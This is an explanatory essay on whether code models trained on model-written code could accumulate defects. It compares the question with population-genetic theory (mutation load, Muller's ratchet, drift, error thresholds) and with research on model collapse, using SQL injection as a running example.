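# Can training on model-written code accumulate defects as populations accumulate harmful mutations?

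## How code written by models returns as training data

A code model is a language model that writes or edits code. Companies and universities train code models largely on public code, especially from repositories on GitHub, each of which holds one project's files and the history of their changes. Programmers now publish code there that such models helped write, so a later model can learn from an earlier model's output, including its mistakes. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) warn in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that without review, this amounts to self-training on the scale of whole repositories.

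### How a code model learns

Training begins with a corpus, a very large collection of code and text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives part of a file and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the training material for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a code model anyone can download, included source files in 370 programming languages, proposed changes, code reviews and programming web pages, up to 30 September 2025.

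This procedure does not depend on whether the code works. If 30 of every 100 programs in the corpus that search a database do it unsafely, a model that fits the corpus perfectly will write the unsafe version about 30 times in 100.

*Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated code, attributes one persistent flaw to this kind of imitation. A C program has to calculate how much memory it needs, and if the calculation overflows, the program gets too little. Most C code on the internet doesn't guard against this. The models' code didn't either, and explicitly telling them to add a guard had no measurable effect. The study infers the cause from how consistently the models fail.

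Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each with its later fix, and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a public dataset used to train several open code models. They then had the models complete each line. The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, especially when only the bug was in the dataset. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since the dataset contained the fix alone about twice as often as the bug alone. Programmers had made these mistakes in the same places, so the bugs may also look natural there. The models had still learned something about the correct code. In 77 to 79% of the pairs where only the bug was in the dataset, the least probable token in the fix was more probable than the least probable token in the bug. A single bad example seems to have little effect. *SoK* (2025),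 a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that current models mostly avoid copying a vulnerability that appears once in the prompt.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of requests with good answers. The Qwen Team filtered some of these answers for correctness and security, and had another model act as the user and try to run the code. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score often comes from unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Training on these scores rewards correctness directly, but only as far as the tests check it. The Qwen Team also added tasks that required the model to write secure code or fix a vulnerability.

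### Kinds of defect, and one example

A defect is any flaw in code. A bug makes the program behave wrongly. A code smell, such as one block of code copied into ten places, does not change how the program behaves but makes it hard to maintain. A vulnerability lets an attacker misuse the program.

Two public catalogues cover security flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE hosts, lists types of weakness. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records individual published vulnerabilities in particular products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to do harm.

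One weakness will serve as the example from here on. A shop's website lets customers search their own orders. The program builds a command in SQL, the standard language for databases, by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user + "' AND product = '" + typed + "'"
```

A customer who types `lamp` sees their lamp orders. Another types `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "lamp" ends the text early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition now holds for every row, and this customer receives everybody's orders. The weakness is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for it, works through a similar case and recommends the parameterized query, which sends the command and the typed text to the database separately:

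```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?", (user, typed))
```

SQL injection is old and still common. It ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. It is also easy to miss because the mistake and the harm occur in different places. According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, the error occurs where the program fails to check its input properly, and the damage occurs only where the database processes the finished command. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers, note that vulnerable code can compile and run correctly, so ordinary tests do not replace security checks. Some tests can still catch the pasted query. MITRE's entry mentions the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe breaks such a query even without an attacker, so a test that searches for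 O'Reilly will expose the flaw, while one that searches for Smith will miss it.

A flaw that one model passes to the next is usually a type of mistake, which is classified as a CWE. A model that learns from old code to paste user input into a database query, and does the same in the code for a new online shop, has passed on CWE-89 (SQL injection). A new CVE, which identifies a specific vulnerability, appears only if someone finds the vulnerability in a product and publishes it. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code also share a single CVE. CVE counts are therefore a poor guide to how often models write a given flaw.

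### The loop, step by step

| Step | How a defect enters | How it multiplies | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes code | The model makes a new mistake | The model repeats a pattern from its training data | The model runs its draft and corrects it |
| A developer merges the code | Hand edits add bugs | Developers paste the code into other projects | A compiler, test or reviewer rejects it |
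| A laboratory crawls the repository | Libraries change and old code stops working | Forks (copies of whole projects) and outdated versions come along | The crawl picks up a repaired version |
| The laboratory filters the dataset | A model rewrites files and adds errors | Defective files that look tidy survive while others go | Duplicate removal, syntax checks and quality scores drop the file |
| The laboratory trains the next model | Training leaves gaps that the model fills with guesses | The model imitates frequent patterns | Fine-tuning and test-based rewards favour the clean version |

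Suppose a model has written the pasted query for a developer. To get it into a shared project, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change. The project may then compile the code, run tests, scan it with an analysis tool and have a colleague read it. Any check that decides what code stays is a gate. The compiler will accept the pasted query and the tests probably will too, so catching a defect depends largely on the colleague. Song and colleagues separate external gates, whose rule does not depend on the model, from self-gates, in which a model judges its own output. A failing test blocks bad code even if the model that wrote it has got worse, but a model's reviews of its own code can get worse along with the code. Song and colleagues expect more projects to leave review to AI because people cannot keep up with the volume.

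Once the change is in a public repository, a crawler can copy it, and later repairs do not reach the copy. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) compared The Stack v2 with the recorded history of nearly all public projects. It found that 17% of the dataset's file versions had newer versions, and about 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. The median update dated from June 2020 and the dataset came out in 2024, so its makers could have used many of the repaired files. Code can also stop working without anyone changing it. He et al. give the example of urllib2, a Python library that worked for years but does not exist in Python 3. A model that learned from the old files may still call it.

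Filtering removes most raw code, but often for reasons that have little to do with defects. In *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance Seed (2025) report that removing duplicates and files with syntax errors cut their raw GitHub data by about 98%. They then had a language model score a sample of 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a small model to imitate those scores, and removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of the files. The scoring instructions mention logical errors under reusability but include no criterion for security, so a well-commented, neatly divided program with the pasted query in it could score highly. Machine-generated files that carry a label such as "generated by Django" score zero under the same instructions, but code from a language model need not carry a label.

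Then the next model trains on what remains. Jahanshahi and Mockus compare this with ordinary copying of code between projects, except that training hides where the code came from. When a programmer copies a vulnerable file, anyone who finds the vulnerability can search for other copies. A model that has learned the pasted query writes it with new variable names in a new program, with no link to the source. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they assumed flawed training files affect what models write, and did not measure the effect.

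### Crawled code and laboratory code

Laboratories also generate their own training material, called synthetic data, so some model-written code reaches a model without passing through a public repository. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) turned public code in 15 languages into more than 500 billion tokens of synthetic data, including improved rewrites, exercises, dialogues and records of running programs. Many corpora mix public code with synthetic data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists raw files from public repositories and code pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, alongside synthetic sets for code review, rewriting and translation between programming languages.

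A laboratory that generates synthetic code knows which model wrote it and chooses the checks it must pass. The Qwen Team had a larger, earlier model work through programming tasks in environments where the code could run, and discarded the attempts that failed. Laboratories generally cannot tell which files in crawled code were written by a model or what checks they went through. Synthetic code therefore probably contains fewer of the defects that tests detect. The advantage is smaller for the pasted query, unless somebody has written a test for it.

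The Qwen Team's repair exercises also leave out flaws that no test detects. The team planted bugs in working projects to create about 800,000 tasks in which a model must find and fix the fault. These bugs are harmless as training material because the model learns to produce the repair. But the team kept a planted bug only if the project's existing tests failed on it.

The two supplies also mix. The Qwen Team used a model to tidy up crawled web pages before training on them. When the team tried freer rewriting, such as into the style of an encyclopedia, the model sometimes invented references and web addresses, and the team went back to changes that preserved the original content. In the other direction, Gupta and colleagues have put their synthetic data online, where other laboratories can train on it.

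### Three meanings of "accumulate"

Defects can accumulate simply because there is more code. If 2% of a million programs contain the pasted query, attackers have 20,000 openings. If the pool grows tenfold and the share stays the same, they have 200,000. The defect load, meaning the share of programs in a pool that carry a given defect, is still 2%. Security teams have good reason to worry about the larger number, but the next model learns from a mixture no worse than before.

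The load may also rise for some generations, each one trip round the loop, and then level off. It might climb from 2% to 5% and stay there because gates and repairs remove defective programs as fast as models add them. Or it may keep rising until clean examples are so scarce that models no longer learn the safe version. The number of defects will almost certainly grow as long as people keep publishing code, so the question here is whether the load levels off or rises until clean code is lost. Three or four generations may not be enough to tell, because the load rises at first in both cases. The answer may also differ between defects, since a missing bracket, which any compiler rejects, is much less likely to persist than the pasted query.

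Population geneticists have long studied a similar process. Copying DNA produces mutations, many of them harmful, and offspring inherit them. Chance affects which variants a small population passes on, and selection works against carriers that leave fewer offspring. In the code loop, a model's mistakes correspond to mutation, training to inheritance, and the gates to selection, while the finite dataset introduces chance. The theory is useful because it allows for two outcomes: harmful variants often settle at a steady frequency, but under some conditions a population permanently loses the members with the fewest harmful mutations. The comparison is imperfect. A model learns from millions of files rather than inheriting from two parents, and old human code can stay in the pool for as long as laboratories keep it. Programmers also repair defects on purpose, whereas mutations undo earlier ones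 only by chance.

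## How harmful mutations build up in populations

A mutation changes one or more letters of an organism's DNA, and almost all mutations that have an effect are harmful. Yet most species survive for a very long time. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread or die out, has several explanations for this and some reasons to find it surprising.

### Fitness and genetic load

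In a 1937 paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane defined the fitness of a genotype, meaning a particular genetic make-up, as half the average number of offspring its carriers leave, since each offspring has two parents. A genotype with a fitness of 1 exactly replaces itself. The average fitness of a species must stay very close to 1 in the long run, because at 1.01 a population would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. Every species that biologists have examined closely includes some members with harmful genes, so Haldane concluded that individuals without any such genes must have a fitness above 1.

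Most calculations use only relative fitness, so geneticists often set the best genotype's fitness to 1 and compare the others with it. The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which a mutation reduces its carrier's fitness. If s is 0.01, carriers leave 99 offspring for every 100 left by non-carriers, and if s is 1, they leave none. The mutation rate, u, is the chance that an offspring acquires a given harmful mutation that its parent did not have.

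Genetic load is the fraction by which a population's average fitness falls below that of the best genotype. Whitlock and Bürger (2004), in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, trace the term to *Our load of mutations* (1950) by the American geneticist Hermann Muller. Muller was concerned with how many individuals must die or fail to reproduce to rid a population of its new mutations.

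### The balance between mutation and selection

The simplest case is a haploid population, in which each individual has one copy of every gene, and which is so large that chance plays no part. Suppose a share q of its members carry a certain harmful mutation. In each generation selection acts first, and then copying adds new mutants:

```
average fitness              = (1 - q) + q(1 - s) = 1 - sq
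clean share after selection  = (1 - q) / (1 - sq)
clean share after copying    = (1 - q)(1 - u) / (1 - sq)
```

If a share q of a population carries a harmful mutation that reduces reproduction by a fraction s, selection raises the share without it from 1 − q to (1 − q)/(1 − sq). New mutations, which affect a fraction u of the remaining mutation-free offspring, then multiply that share by 1 − u. The share stays at 1 − q from one generation to the next when 1 − sq = 1 − u, which gives q = u/s. Geneticists call this steady state mutation-selection balance.

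If a mutation appears in one of every 1,000 offspring and lowers its carriers' fitness by 10%, 1% of the population will carry it. If it lowers their fitness by only 1%, the share rises to 10%. The average fitness is 0.999 in both cases, so the load is 0.001, which equals the mutation rate. This result is Haldane's principle. A milder mutation does less harm to each carrier but stays in the population longer, so more individuals carry it, and the two effects cancel. Haldane's own example was a dominant gene in a species with two copies of each gene, where a single bad copy is enough to do harm. If the mutation arises once in a million copies, two individuals in a million carry it when it is lethal, and two in a thousand when it lowers fitness by 0.1%. The load is two in a million in both cases. The principle also holds when there are many kinds of mutant with different fitnesses, as *Phenotypic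 Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* shows for a large asexual population.

The time it takes to reach the balance depends on s, even though the load doesn't. Starting from a population with no mutants, the mutation that reduces fitness by 10% gets halfway to its final frequency in about 7 generations, and the one that reduces it by 1% takes about 70. The two curves look almost the same over the first few generations because both rise by about u per generation.

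The balance exists only if s is greater than u. Otherwise mutation turns clean individuals into mutants faster than selection can raise the clean type's share of the population, and the clean type disappears. Haldane likewise required the harm to be large enough to keep the gene rare.

### Many mutations at once

Harmful mutations can occur at many sites in a genome. Suppose each individual gets an average of U new ones, and each multiplies fitness by 1 − s, whatever other mutations the individual has. The number of harmful mutations per individual then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events.

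If individuals start a generation with an average of m mutations, selection against those with more mutations lowers the average to m(1 − s), and copying then adds U. The average is stable when m(1 − s) + U = m, so m = U/s. The average fitness is then e^(−U), where e is about 2.718. Haldane reached the same formula by multiplying the small losses at each gene. With U at 0.5 and s at 0.05, individuals carry an average of 10 harmful mutations, and their average fitness is 0.61 times that of an individual with none. This load of 39% again depends only on the mutation rate.

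### Muller's ratchet

The Poisson distribution also gives the share of individuals with no harmful mutations, e^(−U/s). In a population of N individuals, their expected number is N × e^(−U/s), a formula the mathematician John Haigh derived in 1978. This group never disappears from an infinite population, but in a real one its expected number may be only a few individuals, or less than one.

Harmful mutations build up most readily in species that reproduce without sex. An asexual parent passes on its entire genome, so its offspring carry at least as many mutations as it does, except in the rare case where a new mutation undoes an earlier one. If by chance no mutation-free individual leaves a mutation-free offspring, that group disappears, and the rest of the population can recreate it only through one of these rare reversals. Individuals with one mutation now have the fewest in the population,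 and chance can eliminate them in the same way. Muller described this process in 1964 and compared it to a ratchet, a wheel that can turn only one way.

The table shows four asexual populations that all have a U of 0.5.

| Population size (N) | Cost of each mutation (s) | Average mutations per individual (U/s) | Expected number with none | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 454 | They persist for a very long time |
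| 10,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | They disappear |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2 | 1,353 | They persist for a very long time |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.00014 | They disappear |

Haldane's formula predicts a load of 39% for all four populations, so the load is a poor predictor of which ones will deteriorate. Population size alone isn't enough to predict this either. The last population is a thousand times larger than the third, but its mutations are so mild that they spread to almost every member. Each turn of the ratchet then lowers fitness by another 2%.

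Sex can reverse the ratchet through recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents. If one parent has a harmful mutation in one place and the other has one somewhere else, some of their children will inherit neither. In *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*, Lynch and Gabriel (1990) concluded that recombination practically stops the decline once a population has more than about a dozen breeding members, although they did not simulate sexual populations larger than eight because the survival times grew too fast to compute.

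### The drift barrier

Recombination does not help against mutations so mild that selection hardly affects them. Even a mutation that has no effect on fitness changes in frequency between generations, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Over enough generations, this process, called genetic drift, either removes the mutation or spreads it to the whole population (fixation).

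In a haploid population of N individuals, drift takes roughly N generations to carry a variant to fixation. Over that time, selection multiplies the ratio of individuals without a harmful mutation to those with it by about e^(sN), where s is the fraction by which the mutation reduces fitness. In a population of 1,000, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% shifts the ratio by a factor of about 22,000, so drift almost never fixes it. If the mutation reduces fitness by only 0.01%, selection shifts the ratio by a factor of 1.1 over the same 1,000 generations, and random fluctuations are much larger than that. Selection therefore stops working when s is well below 1/N, a limit known as the drift barrier.

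For sexual species with two copies of each gene, Whitlock and Bürger estimate that chance largely decides a harmful mutation's fate if a single copy reduces fitness by less than about 1/(2N), where N is the population size. In a population of 100, a new mutation with no effect has a 0.5% chance of fixation, or spreading to the whole population. By their formula, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.05% has nearly the same chance, 0.45%, but one that reduces it by 2% has a 0.0014% chance. In a population of 1,000, a mutation that reduces fitness by only 0.5% has about a 1 in 50 billion chance of fixation.

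The N in these formulas is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. It is often a tenth of the head count or less, partly because a few individuals leave most of the offspring and partly because a few years of very low numbers have a lasting effect.

Whitlock and Bürger note that the mutations that do the most damage in the long run lie close to the barrier, with a selection coefficient s of about 0.4 divided by the effective population size. Much milder mutations become fixed more often but do little harm, and more severe ones almost never become fixed.

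Below the barrier, a larger population gives no protection. It produces more mutations, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of fixation, so harmful mutations become fixed about as fast as they occur in a single line of descent. Geneticists sometimes call this Ohta's ratchet, after Tomoko Ohta, and it operates in sexual populations too. Mutation in the opposite direction eventually limits it. If good letters turn bad at a rate u and bad ones turn back at a rate v, the bad version settles at a share of u/(u + v), or half when the rates are equal.

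### Eigen's error threshold

The German chemist Manfred Eigen reached a different limit in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved any information. Imagine sequences of L letters, each of which the copying process gets wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L. Suppose the best sequence makes A copies in the time that any other sequence makes one, and ignore the tiny chance that a faulty sequence mutates back into the best one. When the best sequence is rare, it gains ground only if the number of perfect copies it makes is greater than 1:

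```
A × (1 - u)^L > 1,   or approximately   L < ln(A) / u
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a twofold advantage and one error per 100 letters, the limit is about 69 letters. A sequence of 50 letters produces a perfect copy 60.5% of the time, or 1.21 perfect copies for every copy a rival makes, so it persists and settles at 21% of the population. A sequence of 100 letters makes only 0.73 perfect copies for every copy a rival makes and dies out, even though it multiplies twice as fast as any rival. Cutting the error rate tenfold would allow a sequence ten times as long. Allowing that length through selection alone would require raising the best sequence's advantage from 2 to 1,024.

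Eigen's result raises a puzzle about the origin of life. Without enzymes that correct copying errors, the limit on a sequence's length is probably about 100 letters, but a sequence that encodes such an enzyme has to be much longer.

With a single site, Eigen's condition reduces to the haploid model's condition that u must be smaller than s. With many sites, the threshold depends on the strong assumption that all faulty sequences are equally unfit. Once a sequence has one error, further errors do not lower its fitness, so selection does not remove them. If every extra error instead multiplies fitness by 1 − s, as in the model behind the ratchet, a share e^(−U/s) of an infinite population remains free of errors however high the mutation rate. There is then no sharp threshold, although the share may be so small that any real population would lose its error-free sequences.

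### Mutational meltdown

Eigen's model and the usual model of the ratchet both assume that the population doesn't shrink as harmful mutations build up. Lynch and Gabriel dropped this assumption. In their simulations, harmful mutations lower the chance of surviving to adulthood. At first the population stays the same size, because the survivors produce enough young to fill the habitat again. Once survival falls too far, they can't, and the population shrinks. Drift is stronger in a smaller population, so more harmful mutations reach fixation, survival falls further, and the population eventually goes extinct. Lynch and Gabriel named this feedback a mutational meltdown.

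One set of simulations followed populations of up to 32 asexual individuals, with 0.6 new mutations per individual each generation, each reducing fitness by 2.5%. The mutation rate and effect came from fruit flies. Mutations accumulated at 0.45 per individual per generation, so selection removed only a quarter of them. Populations began to die out when the average chance of survival dropped below about 25%, and nearly all were gone within another 150 generations. Extinction times varied little, considering how much depended on chance.

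For a given mutation rate, populations went extinct faster when each mutation was more harmful. The ratchet turns more slowly when mutations are severe, but each turn reduces fitness more, and in small populations this larger loss outweighed the slower pace.

Lynch and Gabriel found some evidence from real organisms by reanalysing an experiment on *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Researchers had kept small groups of lines reproducing without sex and replaced any line that stopped dividing. Groups of one line lasted 142 cell divisions on average, and groups of fifteen lasted 386. The cells' ability to divide declined gradually, which fits a build-up of mutations better than a built-in lifespan. However, Lynch and Gabriel inferred the mutations from this decline and did not observe them.

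A meltdown and an error threshold can both lead to the loss of the best genotype, but their causes and remedies differ. Above Eigen's threshold, even an infinitely large population loses the best sequence, though the total number of sequences need not fall. Only more accurate copying, a shorter sequence or stronger selection will help. A meltdown depends on the population being small, so a larger population can prevent it or postpone it for a very long time. Recombination and mutations that repair earlier damage also help.

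A shrinking population also produces fewer beneficial mutations. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2024) call this a mutational drought and compare its effect with meltdown's in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*. In their main example, harmful mutations are 100 times as common as beneficial ones, and a population needs about 3,700 members for their effects to cancel out. When a population near that size shrinks, the drop in gains from beneficial mutations is 85% as large as the rise in losses from harmful ones. If the environment is also changing, even slowly, the drought usually matters more than meltdown.

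### The load paradox

If U is well above 1, the formula e^(−U) gives results that are hard to believe. Mawass and colleagues explain how geneticists estimate a minimum U for humans. About 55% of our 6 billion DNA letters, counting both copies of the genome, lie outside the remains of inactive genetic parasites. That part has evolved 5.7% more slowly than the rest, presumably because selection removed that share of its mutations. At the measured mutation rate, this gives about 2.2 new harmful mutations per person, though some researchers think the true number is closer to 10. According to *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, if harmful mutations killed independently of one another, a U of 2.2 would give an average fitness of 0.11. This means 89% of children would die of their mutations, and each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population stable.

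Kondrashov (1995) posed a harder version of the problem in *Contamination of the Genome by Very Slightly Deleterious Mutations*, subtitled "Why have we not died 100 times over". Many vertebrates have an effective population size of about 10,000 and a genome of about a billion letters. Selection cannot control a mutation that reduces fitness by less than about 1/40,000, so each site where such a mutation can occur ends up with the bad letter about half the time. One such mutation is practically harmless, but there may be a great many of them. If they can occur at 10% of all sites and each reduces fitness by a millionth on average, an individual with two copies of the genome carries about 100 million. Their combined harm is 100 "lethal equivalents", enough to kill the individual 100 times over.

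One answer is that selection is mostly relative, or "soft". Suppose a field has room for 100 plants and receives 1,000 seeds. Nine hundred will die whatever their genes, and if the dead are mainly those with the most mutations, selection removes mutations without any additional deaths. The standard calculation also compares the average individual with one that has no harmful mutations. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argue that no such person has ever existed. If 5% of the genome matters and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the chance that someone has none is about e^(−320). Such a person would be 4.95 times as fit as the average. The fittest person likely to exist among a billion would be only 1.56 times as fit, which is a plausible difference in number of children.

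In *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2023) argue that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assumed milder mutations than the evidence suggests. In their simulations, two people typically differ in fitness by 15 to 40%, which they consider large enough to matter for health. But they agree that these differences do not threaten the survival of the species.

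Relative selection deals fairly well with the first version of the paradox, in which the mutations are rare and people differ in how many they have. It deals less well with Kondrashov's version, because everyone carries the mutations that drift has fixed. Comparing living people won't reveal these mutations, and they don't affect who wins a competition. But they harm every member of the species, and if the damage grows without limit, eventually even the winners will be unable to reproduce.

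Kondrashov also considered synergistic epistasis, an interaction in which each additional mutation does more harm than the one before. This can hold back the build-up because, once enough mutations are present, the harm from the next one exceeds the drift barrier and selection begins to act against it. Synergistic epistasis also makes each death remove more mutations. Suppose individuals carry 100 mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the half with the most fail to reproduce. The survivors average 92, so the population can take on 8 new mutations per individual each generation and lose only half its members. If the mutations acted independently, a U of 8 would leave an average fitness of 0.0003.

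The example works only if something keeps restoring the differences between individuals, as recombination does. *Deleterious mutations as an evolutionary factor. 1. The advantage of recombination* (Kondrashov, 1984) analyses the extreme case, in which only individuals with fewer than a critical number of mutations survive. Sexual reproduction has an advantage in that case. *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis* (Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues) reports some evidence of synergy in natural populations of both species. It is less clear that synergy is strong enough among the very mild mutations that cause Kondrashov's problem, because their individual effects are far too small to measure.

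The sharpest disagreement is about whether beneficial mutations can resolve the paradox. Kondrashov wrote in 1995 that they could not. Matheson and colleagues think they can, because one large improvement can make up for many small losses. For example, a better chaperone, a protein that helps others fold, can compensate for slight folding defects in many proteins. In one of their simulations, 56,255 harmful and 6,387 beneficial mutations spread to the whole population over 200,000 generations, but the average beneficial one had an effect about 100 times as large.

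Such compensation slows a population's adaptation to its surroundings, by about 13% on average when U is 2 and by 55% when U is 10. It also requires new beneficial mutations to raise fitness by at least 0.1 to 0.3% on average. Matheson and colleagues find this entirely plausible, though they say the true figure is very uncertain. Their explanation seems the most convincing for the mildest mutations, because these can stay in the genome while improvements elsewhere offset the damage, so selection does not have to act on each one separately.

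## What repeated sampling does to a model trained on its own output

A model trained on text or code from an earlier model learns from only a finite sample of what that model could have written. Each round of training loses some information about the original data, and after enough rounds the models can become useless. Researchers call this model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account, describes two stages. In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

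### How collapse happens

A very simple code model might only record how often each way of searching a database appears in its training data, then write new programs at the same frequencies. People wrote its 1,000 training programs, of which 700 use the parameterized query, 299 the pasted query, and one an unusual but safe method. The model writes 1,000 new programs, and the next model trains only on those.

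The unusual method has a 37% chance of not appearing among the new programs. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can write it. The common methods survive, but their numbers change. The pasted query might appear in 285 programs, or in 315. The next model starts from that number, with no tendency to return to 299, so the deviations add up. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain must end with every program using the same method. Each method's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original data, so the pasted query would be the one left in about 30% of chains.

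Real networks also make fitting errors. A network may be unable to represent the data, just as a single bell curve cannot represent data with two peaks. Or training may not reach the best fit the network allows. Fitting errors can partly cancel the sampling error or make it worse, and a larger sample does not necessarily remove them.

Shumailov and colleagues then tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained only on generated text, but the damage was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the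 original articles. In one example, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Sampling error explains only part of this. Over the generations, the output concentrated on sequences that were highly probable under the first model, as the simple model predicts. But it also came to include sequences that the first model would never have produced. Resampling alone cannot create new sequences, so these must come from fitting errors. The team also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and therefore favored common phrases independently of chance.

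### The same process as genetic drift

The simple model is mathematically identical to the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. Each generation in that process is a random sample of the last, and one parent can contribute several times. The training programs correspond to individuals, and the ways of searching a database correspond to variants of a gene. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) drew this comparison for language models and image generators. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the correspondence is exact for a text model that draws each word independently. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, built a much broader population genetics of models on this correspondence.

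The comparison gives an exact rate for the loss of variety. Let H be the chance that two programs from the same model use different methods, which is 42% in the example. If each generation trains on n programs, then on average:

```
H after one generation  = H0 × (1 - 1/n)
H after t generations   = H0 × (1 - 1/n)^t
```

To see why, pick two programs from the new model. Each repeats the method of one of the n training programs. With probability 1/n, both repeat the same one and are identical. Otherwise, they repeat two programs that the previous model wrote independently, which differ with probability H0.

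With 1,000 programs per generation, diversity falls by 1% in ten generations and halves in about 690. With 50, it falls by 18% in ten generations and halves in 34.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use the same model in *Position* to argue that total collapse is no practical threat. The expected number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data, and the public web holds roughly a quadrillion tokens of text. They estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This is reassuring about language as a whole, but less so about a particular coding decision, where n is the number of independent programs that face the decision. For a little-used library, n might be 50, and copies of the same file don't increase it. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that rare content disappears long before total collapse.

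Riis also examined models that predict each word from the few words before it. When a rare combination of words drops out of the data, such a model falls back on a shorter context and writes something more generic. In Riis's experiment on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, which ran for ten generations with 120,000 new tokens in each, the text stayed fluent but lost its rarer three-word contexts. A code model might similarly keep the usual way of calling a function and lose the variant that an unusual setting requires.

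### What drift does to a defect

In a Wright-Fisher process, the expected frequency of any variant stays the same from one generation to the next. If 2% of the training programs contain a defect, on average 2% of the next training set will contain it. Riis shows that this also holds when models rewrite only part of the corpus. Rewriting a tenth of it each generation, with a batch of the same size, cuts the variance of the random change to a hundredth.

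Drift can leave the average frequency of defects unchanged while individual defects vanish or spread to every program. If 100 unrelated kinds of defect each start in 2% of the relevant programs, then after enough generations of pure drift about 98 will have vanished and about two will be in every relevant program, so the average is still about 2%. A defect that starts in 30% of programs has a 30% chance of spreading to every one. A rising defect load in a single chain of models may therefore be luck, and only repeated runs can show whether there is a trend.

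Correct code faces the same risk. Most C programs, for example, lack the overflow guard mentioned earlier. If 5% have it, drift has a 95% chance of eliminating it and a 5% chance of making it universal. The average share across many chains would again stay the same, at 5%.

Drift alone therefore cannot raise the expected defect load. That requires a bias towards errors. For example, a model might write a defect more often than it appeared in the training data, or a gate might reject clean programs more often than defective ones.

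Drift can still cause permanent losses. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that took its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered the items it had lost, whatever real data it received afterwards. Gilestro likens this to Muller's ratchet, but the simulations reproduce only the ratchet's irreversibility. They include no new harmful mutations, so they explain how good variants can disappear permanently but not how bad ones would accumulate.

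### How much real data a chain of models needs

Genetic drift removes less diversity from a population that receives immigrants. Gilestro treats real data as the immigrants. Each new model trains on n samples from its parent plus m fresh samples from the real data, which have passed some check. Diversity then settles at a steady level, which is about 2m/(2m + 1) of the real data's diversity when m is much smaller than n.

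| Real samples per generation (m) | Share of the real data's diversity that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | None in the long run |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

The size of the inherited sample, n, does not appear in the formula, for a reason known from genetics. Suppose we trace two samples from the latest training set back through the models that produced them. In any generation, there is a chance of about 1/n that both go back to the same sample, in which case they are identical. There is a chance of about 2m/n that one of them goes back to a fresh real sample, in which case they are as likely to differ as two real samples. The overall chance that they differ depends only on the ratio of these two chances, so n cancels out. A larger training set slows drift, but it dilutes the real samples to the same degree.

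Gilestro checked the exact formula by simulating 100 lineages for 500 generations, with 1,000 items of knowledge and 200 inherited samples per generation. Ten real samples, about 5% of this small training set, preserved 95% of the diversity. The same ten would preserve 95% in a set of two million, because the result depends on the number of real samples, not their share. However, the formula describes a final state. With two million inherited samples and ten real ones, getting near that state would take on the order of 100,000 generations, so overall diversity would barely change over any realistic number of generations.

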